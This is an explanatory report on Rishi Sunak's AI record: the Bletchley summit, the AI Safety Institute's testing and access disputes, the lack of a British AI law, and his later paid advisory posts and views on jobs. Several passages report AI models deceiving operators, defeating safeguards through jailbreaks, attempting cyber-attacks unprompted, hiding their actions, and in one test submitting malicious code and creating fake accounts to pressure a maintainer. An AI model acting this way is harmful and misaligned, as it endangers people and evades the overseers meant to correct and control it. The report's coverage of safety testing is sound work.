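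The best-remembered event of the week took place outside the summit itself, on the evening of 2 November, when Sunak interviewed Musk on stage in London. The recording went out on X, Musk's social network. Musk predicted that AI would make work optional and could become a good friend to people, and Sunak challenged neither claim. He also sought Musk's approval for having invited China. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, found the conversation "oddly deferential" and asked whether Downing Street had needed to give up so much control to secure it. Martin, who admired the summit, called the interview a "silly decision". The interview had no effect on policy, but it strengthened the view that Sunak was too impressed by technology executives to press them.

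### How AISI works

Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November by making the Frontier AI Taskforce permanent under a new name, with Ian Hogarth still as chair. Only the Taskforce's safety work moved to the new body. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the job of finding uses for AI in public services stayed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

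Donelan told Parliament that AISI's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its founding paper, names four areas for testing:

- **Misuse:** whether a model makes it easier to carry out a cyber-attack, obtain a biological or chemical weapon or run a large disinformation campaign.
- **Harm to society:** whether it manipulates people, treats some groups unfairly or damages trust in institutions.
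- **Safeguards:** whether a determined user can get past the protections its developer has built in.
- **Loss of control:** whether it can deceive its operators, copy itself without help or resist attempts to stop it.

Sunak wanted the state to do some AI testing itself because some tests require secret knowledge that companies do not have and that a government would be unwise to share. For example, testers need such knowledge to judge whether a chatbot's advice on nerve agents would really help a terrorist.

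According to its founding paper, AISI was "not a regulator". It would not certify any model as safe or have any say in whether a company released one, and its tests might not reveal everything a model could do. For example, a tester who finds no sign that a model can plan a cyber-attack may not have found the right prompt.

AISI needed developers' consent to study models before release, for practical as well as legal reasons. An unreleased model exists only on its developer's computers, so nobody else can use it without the developer's permission. AISI could study a released model like any other customer, but by then criminals could use it too. Parliament could have required companies to give access as a condition of selling their models in Britain, but Sunak chose to rely on good relations with them.

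### What the companies did in 2024

Early evidence is mixed on whether the companies kept their side of the bargain. According to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a summary of a Financial Times report, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing AISI in February 2024 to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a danger. AISI had access to some unreleased models, including Google's Gemini Ultra. The companies' questions were reasonable, since a delay of even a few weeks can set a company back against its competitors, and nobody had settled the answers at Bletchley.

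AISI, now called the AI Security Institute, published its first test results that May, for models that were already public. It found that even "basic" jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, could defeat the safeguards. It also said it had tested one frontier model before its release and reported "real engagement" from the leading companies. One confirmed pre-release test in six months is little compared with Sunak's promise at Bletchley that AISI would be ready to assess the next generation of models before they came out in 2024.

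By November 2024, four months after Sunak left office, AISI had tested 16 models, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). The total probably includes models that were already on sale, so it does not show how often companies gave early access. Officials credited AISI's "world leading" expertise for the cooperation they had received, but also hoped a law would help them work with more companies.

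At the next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted together in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. Each company would decide which risks it considered intolerable and how to measure them, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. These commitments went well beyond anything from Bletchley, and most of the large American developers have since published such plans. But the companies set their own limits and judged for themselves whether they had crossed them, even though Sunak had complained the previous autumn that developers were marking their own homework.

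### Why there was no AI law

Sunak decided in November 2023 not to legislate on frontier AI for the time being. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) records that on 2 November he accepted that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary one day, but argued that Britain could move faster without them for now. Five days later the King's Speech, in which the government lists the laws it plans for the coming year, included a bill on self-driving vehicles but nothing on frontier AI. No AI bill could have passed after Sunak called the general election six months later, on the last day of the Seoul summit.

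That was widely expected to be the last full list before an election. The Commons science and technology committee was among those who criticised the omission, according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest*. In February 2024 ministers accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, but wanted to understand the risks better first. Sunak lost a few months at most to the early election, and he had no frontier AI law because he had decided not to introduce one.

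Labour took the opposite position on the day the summit ended and promised to make companies submit new models for independent tests before release. In its first King's Speech, in July 2024, Keir Starmer's government said it would seek to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but no bill followed. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked ministers, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments were enough. Sunak is responsible for the lack of a law in the first eight months after Bletchley, but Labour has been responsible for the more than two years since.

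### What later governments changed

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on crime and national security and would no longer study bias or freedom of speech. Dropping bias narrowed the remit, and the founding paper had already covered both safety and security. This is hard to reconcile with the OECD's entry on the institute, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), which attributes the new name to a "broader mandate".

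The later summits also moved away from safety, Sunak's subject, and none had the word in its title. France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, where Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration, and India held the AI Impact Summit a year later. Switzerland will host the next one in 2027. Sunak's government started the series and secured the first two hosts after Britain.

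Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026, made the biggest changes to the institutions Sunak had set up. He abolished Sunak's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and gave most of its work to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to attend cabinet, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026).

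Three days later Burnham set up an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, chaired by Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser. Its main job is to spread AI through public services and the economy. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Burnham modelled it on the Covid vaccine team and had Vallance report directly to him. It closely resembled Sunak's own Taskforce in its first months. AISI also moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

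By the end of November Burnham had turned to the dangers of AI, as Sunak had in 2023. After speaking to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He set up and chaired a cabinet committee on AI. He promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The recent Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence.

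AISI's directors had briefed Burnham in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Henry de Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser when AISI began. The money and the new committee are Labour's, but the expertise behind Burnham's warning comes from a body that Sunak founded. Like Sunak, Burnham asked the companies to be open and offered to test their models, but did not mention making either compulsory.

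### Useful tests, uncertain access

In the spring of 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and found an "unprecedented" ability to attack computer systems. The testers had told the model to attack and given it the access it needed, so they did not measure whether it would attack unprompted. Its results improved with more computing power, which suggested that further gains were likely. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and the security minister Dan Jarvis wrote an open letter urging company boards to prioritise cyber-security, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

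In later tests, AI systems attempted cyber-attacks, created fake identities and hid their actions though nobody had asked them to, Eastern Eye reported. In one July test with live internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it. AISI found no resulting harm. The incident is good evidence that AISI looks for the right things, and also that testing can itself be dangerous.

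In September 2026 Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time by not submitting Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that some in Britain began to fear that only the US government would review frontier models in future. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had checked them. The reason quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) was "Because they're American companies".

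On 12 October, after talks with the American government, Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but when asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

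A British law would have helped, though perhaps less than its supporters hope. It could keep an untested model off the British market, and most companies would rather submit to a test than lose their British customers. But it could not overrule an instruction from Washington, and a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might release the model in Britain later, or not at all.

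### How well have the criticisms held up?

Gill and Martin both judged the summit a success soon after it ended, though neither thought it had achieved much. Gill wrote that two weeks earlier the package of announcements would have looked like "the upper end of plausible outcomes", but he called its aims narrow. Martin thought Bletchley "more a conference than a summit", and argued that the realistic alternative had been no meeting at all. He also suggested that the summit had pushed the United States into publishing its own detailed AI policy two days before it began. President Biden had promised that policy in July. The summit may well have hurried its publication, but Sunak can take credit for no more than that.

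Martin had some sympathy with the complaint that Sunak worried too much about remote dangers. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while neglecting the faulty software that let criminals steal data every day. AISI's recent findings make the complaint less persuasive than it was in 2023. AISI originally listed deceiving operators and acting without instructions under loss of control, the most speculative of its four areas, and its testers now find models doing both. These findings are still far from evidence that AI will kill everyone. The critics were also right to fear for the study of bias, but Starmer's government dropped it, not Sunak's.

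The complaint that the summit left people out has held up better. Connected by Data, a British campaign group that helped to organise the open letter of protest before the summit, brought together 11 members of the public to follow the events held around it. They made seven recommendations but did not attend the summit itself. Martin thought that countries such as India, Brazil and Nigeria would also want more say than an "Anglo-American discussion" allowed. All three countries signed the Declaration, but none joined the testing agreement the next day.

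Gill thought the high point of British influence on AI "may already have passed" by the time the summit ended. He wrote that the leaders of the United States and other countries had "humoured" Britain's ambitions as much as they had embraced them, and might not do so again. The White House's request in September 2026 supports his view of the balance of power, since one message from Washington put British access in doubt. But Narayan got the access back, and Britain would have had none to lose if Sunak had not set up a body whose tests the companies valued.

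## What has Sunak done and said about AI since leaving office?

Sunak is still a backbench MP, but since October 2025 he has also advised two companies that his government had asked to open their models to testing. In interviews in 2026 he has talked mainly about jobs, and he is more pessimistic about them than he was as Prime Minister.

### Posts and pay

Former ministers had to consult ACOBA about any job they wanted in the two years after leaving office. ACOBA's *Sunak, Rishi* lists seven posts on which it advised him. The first, in December 2024, was with the Washington Speakers Bureau, which books paid speeches. In January 2025 he became a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution and joined the World Leaders Circle at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The fourth post, in March, was with The Richmond Project, a numeracy charity he founded with his wife. Goldman Sachs, his first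 employer, made him a senior adviser in July, and Microsoft and Anthropic did the same in October.

MPs must declare outside earnings in a public register. The figures below come from that register, as published by UK Parliament and in TheyWorkForYou's *Rishi Sunak* (2026), and from a Microsoft entry that UK Parliament (2026) added in August.

| Post | Declared payment | Estimated hours | Declared as going to charity? |
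|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | £708,694 for five, May 2025 to May 2026 | 19.5 | No |
| Hoover Institution | £173,056 for expenses, July 2025 to February 2026 | Expenses only | No |
| Blavatnik School | Unpaid | – | – |
| Goldman Sachs | £1,096,544 for July to December 2025 | 175 a year | Yes |
| Microsoft | £741,735 for the year to 9 October 2026 | 96 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 3,547 shares, valued at £373,000, for the year to 26 September 2026 | 70 | Yes |
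| Sunday Times column | £28,500 a quarter from October 2025 | 5 a week | Yes |

Microsoft's fee comes to about £7,700 an hour. Sunak told ACOBA that he would give everything he earned from Microsoft and Anthropic to The Richmond Project.

The Anthropic figure is probably far too low now, because it uses the company's private valuation at the start of his contract. Euronews' *Meet the Anthropic founders whose fortunes could grow by billions* (2026) appeared in November, as the company's share listing approached. If Sunak hands over the shares as promised, the gain will go to the charity, which he founded, and he will not profit personally.

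### ACOBA's advice

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) first asked whether either job could look like a reward for something Sunak had done in office. The answer was fairly simple for Anthropic because, according to ACOBA, he had never met the company alone and its agreements with the British government all came after he left.

Sunak's job with Microsoft was a harder case for the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments. The company is one of the government's biggest suppliers, with an agreement expected to be worth about £9 billion over five years. As Prime Minister, Sunak had met its co-founder Bill Gates one-to-one, announced its £2.5 billion investment in British AI infrastructure and skills, and in January 2024 included it in a forum to spread AI through British business. But his government had also passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024,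 which gave the competition regulator new powers that it might use against Microsoft's cloud business. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably think he had taken decisions with the job in mind.

The committee gave two different occasions for the investment announcement, the Bletchley summit and the Global Investment Summit. But the government published the news on 30 November 2023, three days after the investment summit and four weeks after Bletchley.

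ACOBA next considered the information Sunak had from his time in office. He had been out of office for 14 months, Labour had since changed AI policy, and the Cabinet Office could think of no specific information that would give either company an unfair advantage. But the committee thought it hard to show that everything a Prime Minister had learned was out of date.

It worried most about access. Both companies want things from the government, and they were lobbying while ministers were still deciding how to regulate AI. Sunak said that he would work only with the companies' senior leaders, as a sort of "internal think tank" at Anthropic, and would have no contact with the government. ACOBA still thought that if he approached the government for either company, for any reason, it would look like lobbying. For two years after leaving office, he therefore had to accept four limits at each company:

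- He could not lobby the government on the company's behalf, or use his contacts to influence policy or win it funding.
- He could not advise on bids for government contracts, or on the contracts themselves.
- He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and had to avoid subjects where his own decisions as Prime Minister might create a conflict.
- He could not initiate any contact with the government for the company.

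These limits ended in July 2026, two years after Sunak left office, so they covered only the first nine months of his work for the companies. A fifth condition permanently bars him from using privileged information from his time as a minister. As long as he is an MP, House of Commons rules also ban him from lobbying for pay. So he may now help Anthropic prepare a bid for British government work, which he could not do in 2025, but he still may not press ministers to accept it.

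The Cabinet Office had recommended a further restriction on Sunak advising clients or investors he had significant dealings with as Prime Minister, but ACOBA did not include it in its final conditions. The government abolished the committee that same October and divided its work between two other bodies.

### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Some of Sunak's critics objected to the sums. Left Foot Forward, a left-wing news site, calculated in autumn 2025 that he had made more than £587,000 from second jobs since the election, before he had declared anything from Microsoft or Anthropic. The total included about £81,000 in expenses paid by Hoover.

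Others were more concerned about influence. In *Rishi Sunak On AI*, an interview for The House, a magazine about Parliament, Elliott (2026) described him as "paid to keep the regulators at bay". That goes too far, since the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) prohibited that kind of work, and Microsoft and Anthropic had both accepted its conditions. Anthropic also told ACOBA that other senior staff would handle any contact with the government. Sunak said he was delighted to be working with two of the world's leading technology firms, according to Business Today's *Rishi Sunak joins Microsoft and Anthropic as paid adviser* (2025).

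The charitable donations and the ban on lobbying answer the complaint that Sunak is selling access for his own profit, but not the question of whether his decisions in office helped the companies he now advises. ACOBA looked for decisions that had favoured one company in particular and found none. But the decision that probably helped Anthropic most, not legislating in 2023, helped every frontier developer equally. ACOBA did acknowledge that some of his policies might have benefited such companies. There is no evidence that he made them for that reason, and he had argued publicly against an early law two years before he took the jobs.

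The conditions were also hard to police. Elliott reports that Sunak has met Peter Kyle and Liz Kendall, Labour's first two technology secretaries. He also appeared with David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, to promote Britain to AI executives in Delhi. He was free to do this as an MP or a former Prime Minister, provided he was not acting for Microsoft or Anthropic, but outsiders have little way of checking whether he was.

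The argument revived in September 2026, when Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak set up the Taskforce and prepare the Bletchley summit, also joined Anthropic. An openDemocracy article said the move made a joke of Britain's plan for "sovereign" AI, AI that the country controls itself. Its writers had found through freedom of information requests that more than a third of the government's Sovereign AI funding had gone to companies ultimately owned in the United States. They suspected that many of those congratulating Clifford would also leave for Silicon Valley if offered enough money.

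Their complaint is more about where talent and money go than about rule-breaking. But with Clifford's move, two of the main people behind the summit have gone to work for Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. This does not seem to have led Anthropic to favour AISI. Kelly reported that the company left AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1 that same month.

### Was Sunak locked out of Anthropic's models?

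In June 2026 DESIblitz, a British Asian news and lifestyle site, reported that Sunak was "believed to be" among those who could not use Anthropic's most powerful models. It named no source, though the restriction itself was real and much better documented.

On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei to put Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 under export controls, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order applied to all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". According to DW, this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. DESIblitz linked the order to a jailbreak that could remove the models' protections against hacking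 and weapons work. Anthropic did not know its customers' nationalities, so it cut off access for all of them, including Americans.

Sunak is British, so the order would have covered him, and in any case he could not have used the models as a customer. DESIblitz also said he was not thought to have special access as an adviser. The report is therefore plausible, but he would have been in the same position as everyone else who had been using Fable 5 that week.

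*Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that Keir Starmer's government asked for a British exemption from the order and was told there was "zero chance". The order did not last in its original form. By July, AISI, a foreign government body, was testing Mythos 5, and in September the White House was asking only that American officials see new models first.

### Will jobs disappear before new ones appear?

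In 2023 Sunak described AI as a "co-pilot" that would help people with their work. By 2026 he thought it might also replace many workers. That April he told the BBC that graduates were "justified" in worrying about their first jobs, according to HR Grapevine's *Ex-PM Rishi Sunak warns AI is 'flattening' entry-level jobs market* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is already squeezing jobs for young workers, warns Rishi Sunak* reported that chief executives had been telling him privately that "flat is the new up", meaning they expected to expand without hiring many more people.

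He gave his reasons more fully to Elliott. New technologies have always created jobs in the end, but he sees two ways AI could be different. The first is its speed. Electricity took about 70 years to reach 100 million users, he said, the telephone 50, the personal computer 15 and the internet seven, while ChatGPT took two months. If old jobs go that quickly, many people could be out of work before the new ones exist. The second is that AI may affect many kinds of work at once. Workers replaced by machines in one trade could usually find work in another, but AI may affect most of those alternatives too. Sunak called "this time it's different" some of the most dangerous words in English, but thought a different outcome this time likely enough that a leader should not "just assume the best".

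The argument from breadth seems stronger to me than the argument from speed would be on those figures alone.

His figures measure how quickly people tried a free website on computers and phones they already owned, whereas electricity needed power stations and wiring. Companies take much longer to reorganise their work around a new tool than people do to open an account.

The evidence on employment partly supports him. Anthropic's researchers found no clear rise in unemployment, but there are early signs that AI is affecting hiring, according to City AM's *Sunak urges rethink on taxing jobs as AI begins to reshape hiring*. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford found a similar pattern in American payroll records, where employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers.

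In Britain the cause is harder to isolate. In April 2025 Labour raised the tax that employers pay on wages and lowered the salary at which the tax starts, which made junior staff more expensive just as AI was spreading. Chief executives may also prefer to attribute a hiring freeze to AI rather than to weak sales. Fewer entry-level openings would fit the early stages of Sunak's scenario, but they do not yet show that job losses will spread across the economy faster than new work appears.

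His warning is also somewhat at odds with his advice that workers learn AI skills. City AM reported that he wrote in The Times that workers should worry less about AI replacing them than about losing out to people who use it. He has taken free online courses himself and built a tool that summarises 20 episodes of his favourite podcasts. Such skills may help one applicant beat another, but they can't help everyone if companies are hiring fewer people overall.

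### Taxing profits instead of work

Sunak's main remedy is to phase out National Insurance, a tax on wages that both employers and workers pay, and to tax company profits more heavily instead. An employer who hires a graduate on £30,000 pays 15% of everything above £5,000, or £3,750 a year on top of the salary. The employer pays no such tax on software that does the same work. Sunak argues that the tax system therefore pushes companies towards replacing people. He also argues that as AI raises profits and shrinks the wage bill, governments will have to raise money from other sources anyway.

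The direction is sensible, but the sums are very large, as Freelance Informer's *Would a future Chancellor of the Exchequer ever scrap Employer’s National Insurance?* pointed out. National Insurance raises roughly twice as much as corporation tax, the tax on company profits. Corporation tax would have to raise about three times what it does now to replace National Insurance completely. That could happen only over many years and with a huge rise in profits. Much of the profit from AI will also go to American companies that Britain can tax only on their British business.

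Sunak's record on this question is mixed. As Chancellor he raised National Insurance and legislated for a higher rate of corporation tax. As Prime Minister he cut the workers' rate of National Insurance from 12% to 8% and said he hoped to abolish it eventually, and AI has since given him another reason to want that.

### "Everyday AI" and dependence on America

Sunak thinks Britain can do well from AI without building the best models. He told Elliott that it should try to win the race for "everyday AI" by using the technology more widely and sooner than other countries. His favourite example is the printing press. Germans invented it in Mainz, but the Dutch became Europe's publishers. He attributes this to their freedom from censorship and guilds, and to financial markets that let printers protect themselves against changes in the price of paper.

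The history is more complicated than that, because Dutch cities had booksellers' guilds and the authorities banned books, including one by Spinoza in 1674, although they enforced the bans poorly. The larger difficulty is that a Dutch printer could buy or copy a press and keep it, whereas a British company using Claude depends on a model that stays on its owner's computers. In June 2026, one letter from Washington was enough to switch off two such models.

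Sunak accepts part of this. He agrees with Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister who later worked for Meta, that complete British independence in AI is a fiction. He wants to make Britain "indispensable" in some part of the supply chain, so that other countries have a reason not to cut it off. He distrusts governments that try to pick winners, but sees a case for giving promising companies money and computing power. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, goes further, concluding from the June order that Britain cannot rely on its allies and must build much more of the technology itself. Sunak's plan is cheaper and more realistic, but it depends on leverage that Britain lacked in June, when the Americans refused its request within days.

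### Trust, rules and a regret

Sunak worries that people in the West, especially Americans, trust AI much less than people in India, China or the Gulf. He told Elliott that if this continues, the benefits will be lost because AI will be "regulated or banned or just not adopted". He listed regulation as an outcome to avoid, which is striking because he said in 2023 that binding rules would probably be necessary one day.

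He still wants outside checks, however. On Newsnight he said that Claude Mythos, which Anthropic itself had described as better than humans at some hacking tasks, showed why "we shouldn't rely on companies to mark their own homework". He praised Anthropic for letting AISI be the first independent body to test it. He had taken the same position at the Royal Society, where he also used the phrase about homework.

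Sunak thinks Labour broadly continued his work on AI, but that Starmer never made it enough of a priority. He said that a Prime Minister can push only a handful of things through the whole system, and that AI should be one of three. He admits he fell short of this himself: "I wish I had done more on it". In particular, he wishes he had talked to the country more about the coming changes and reassured people about what AI would mean for their families and public services.
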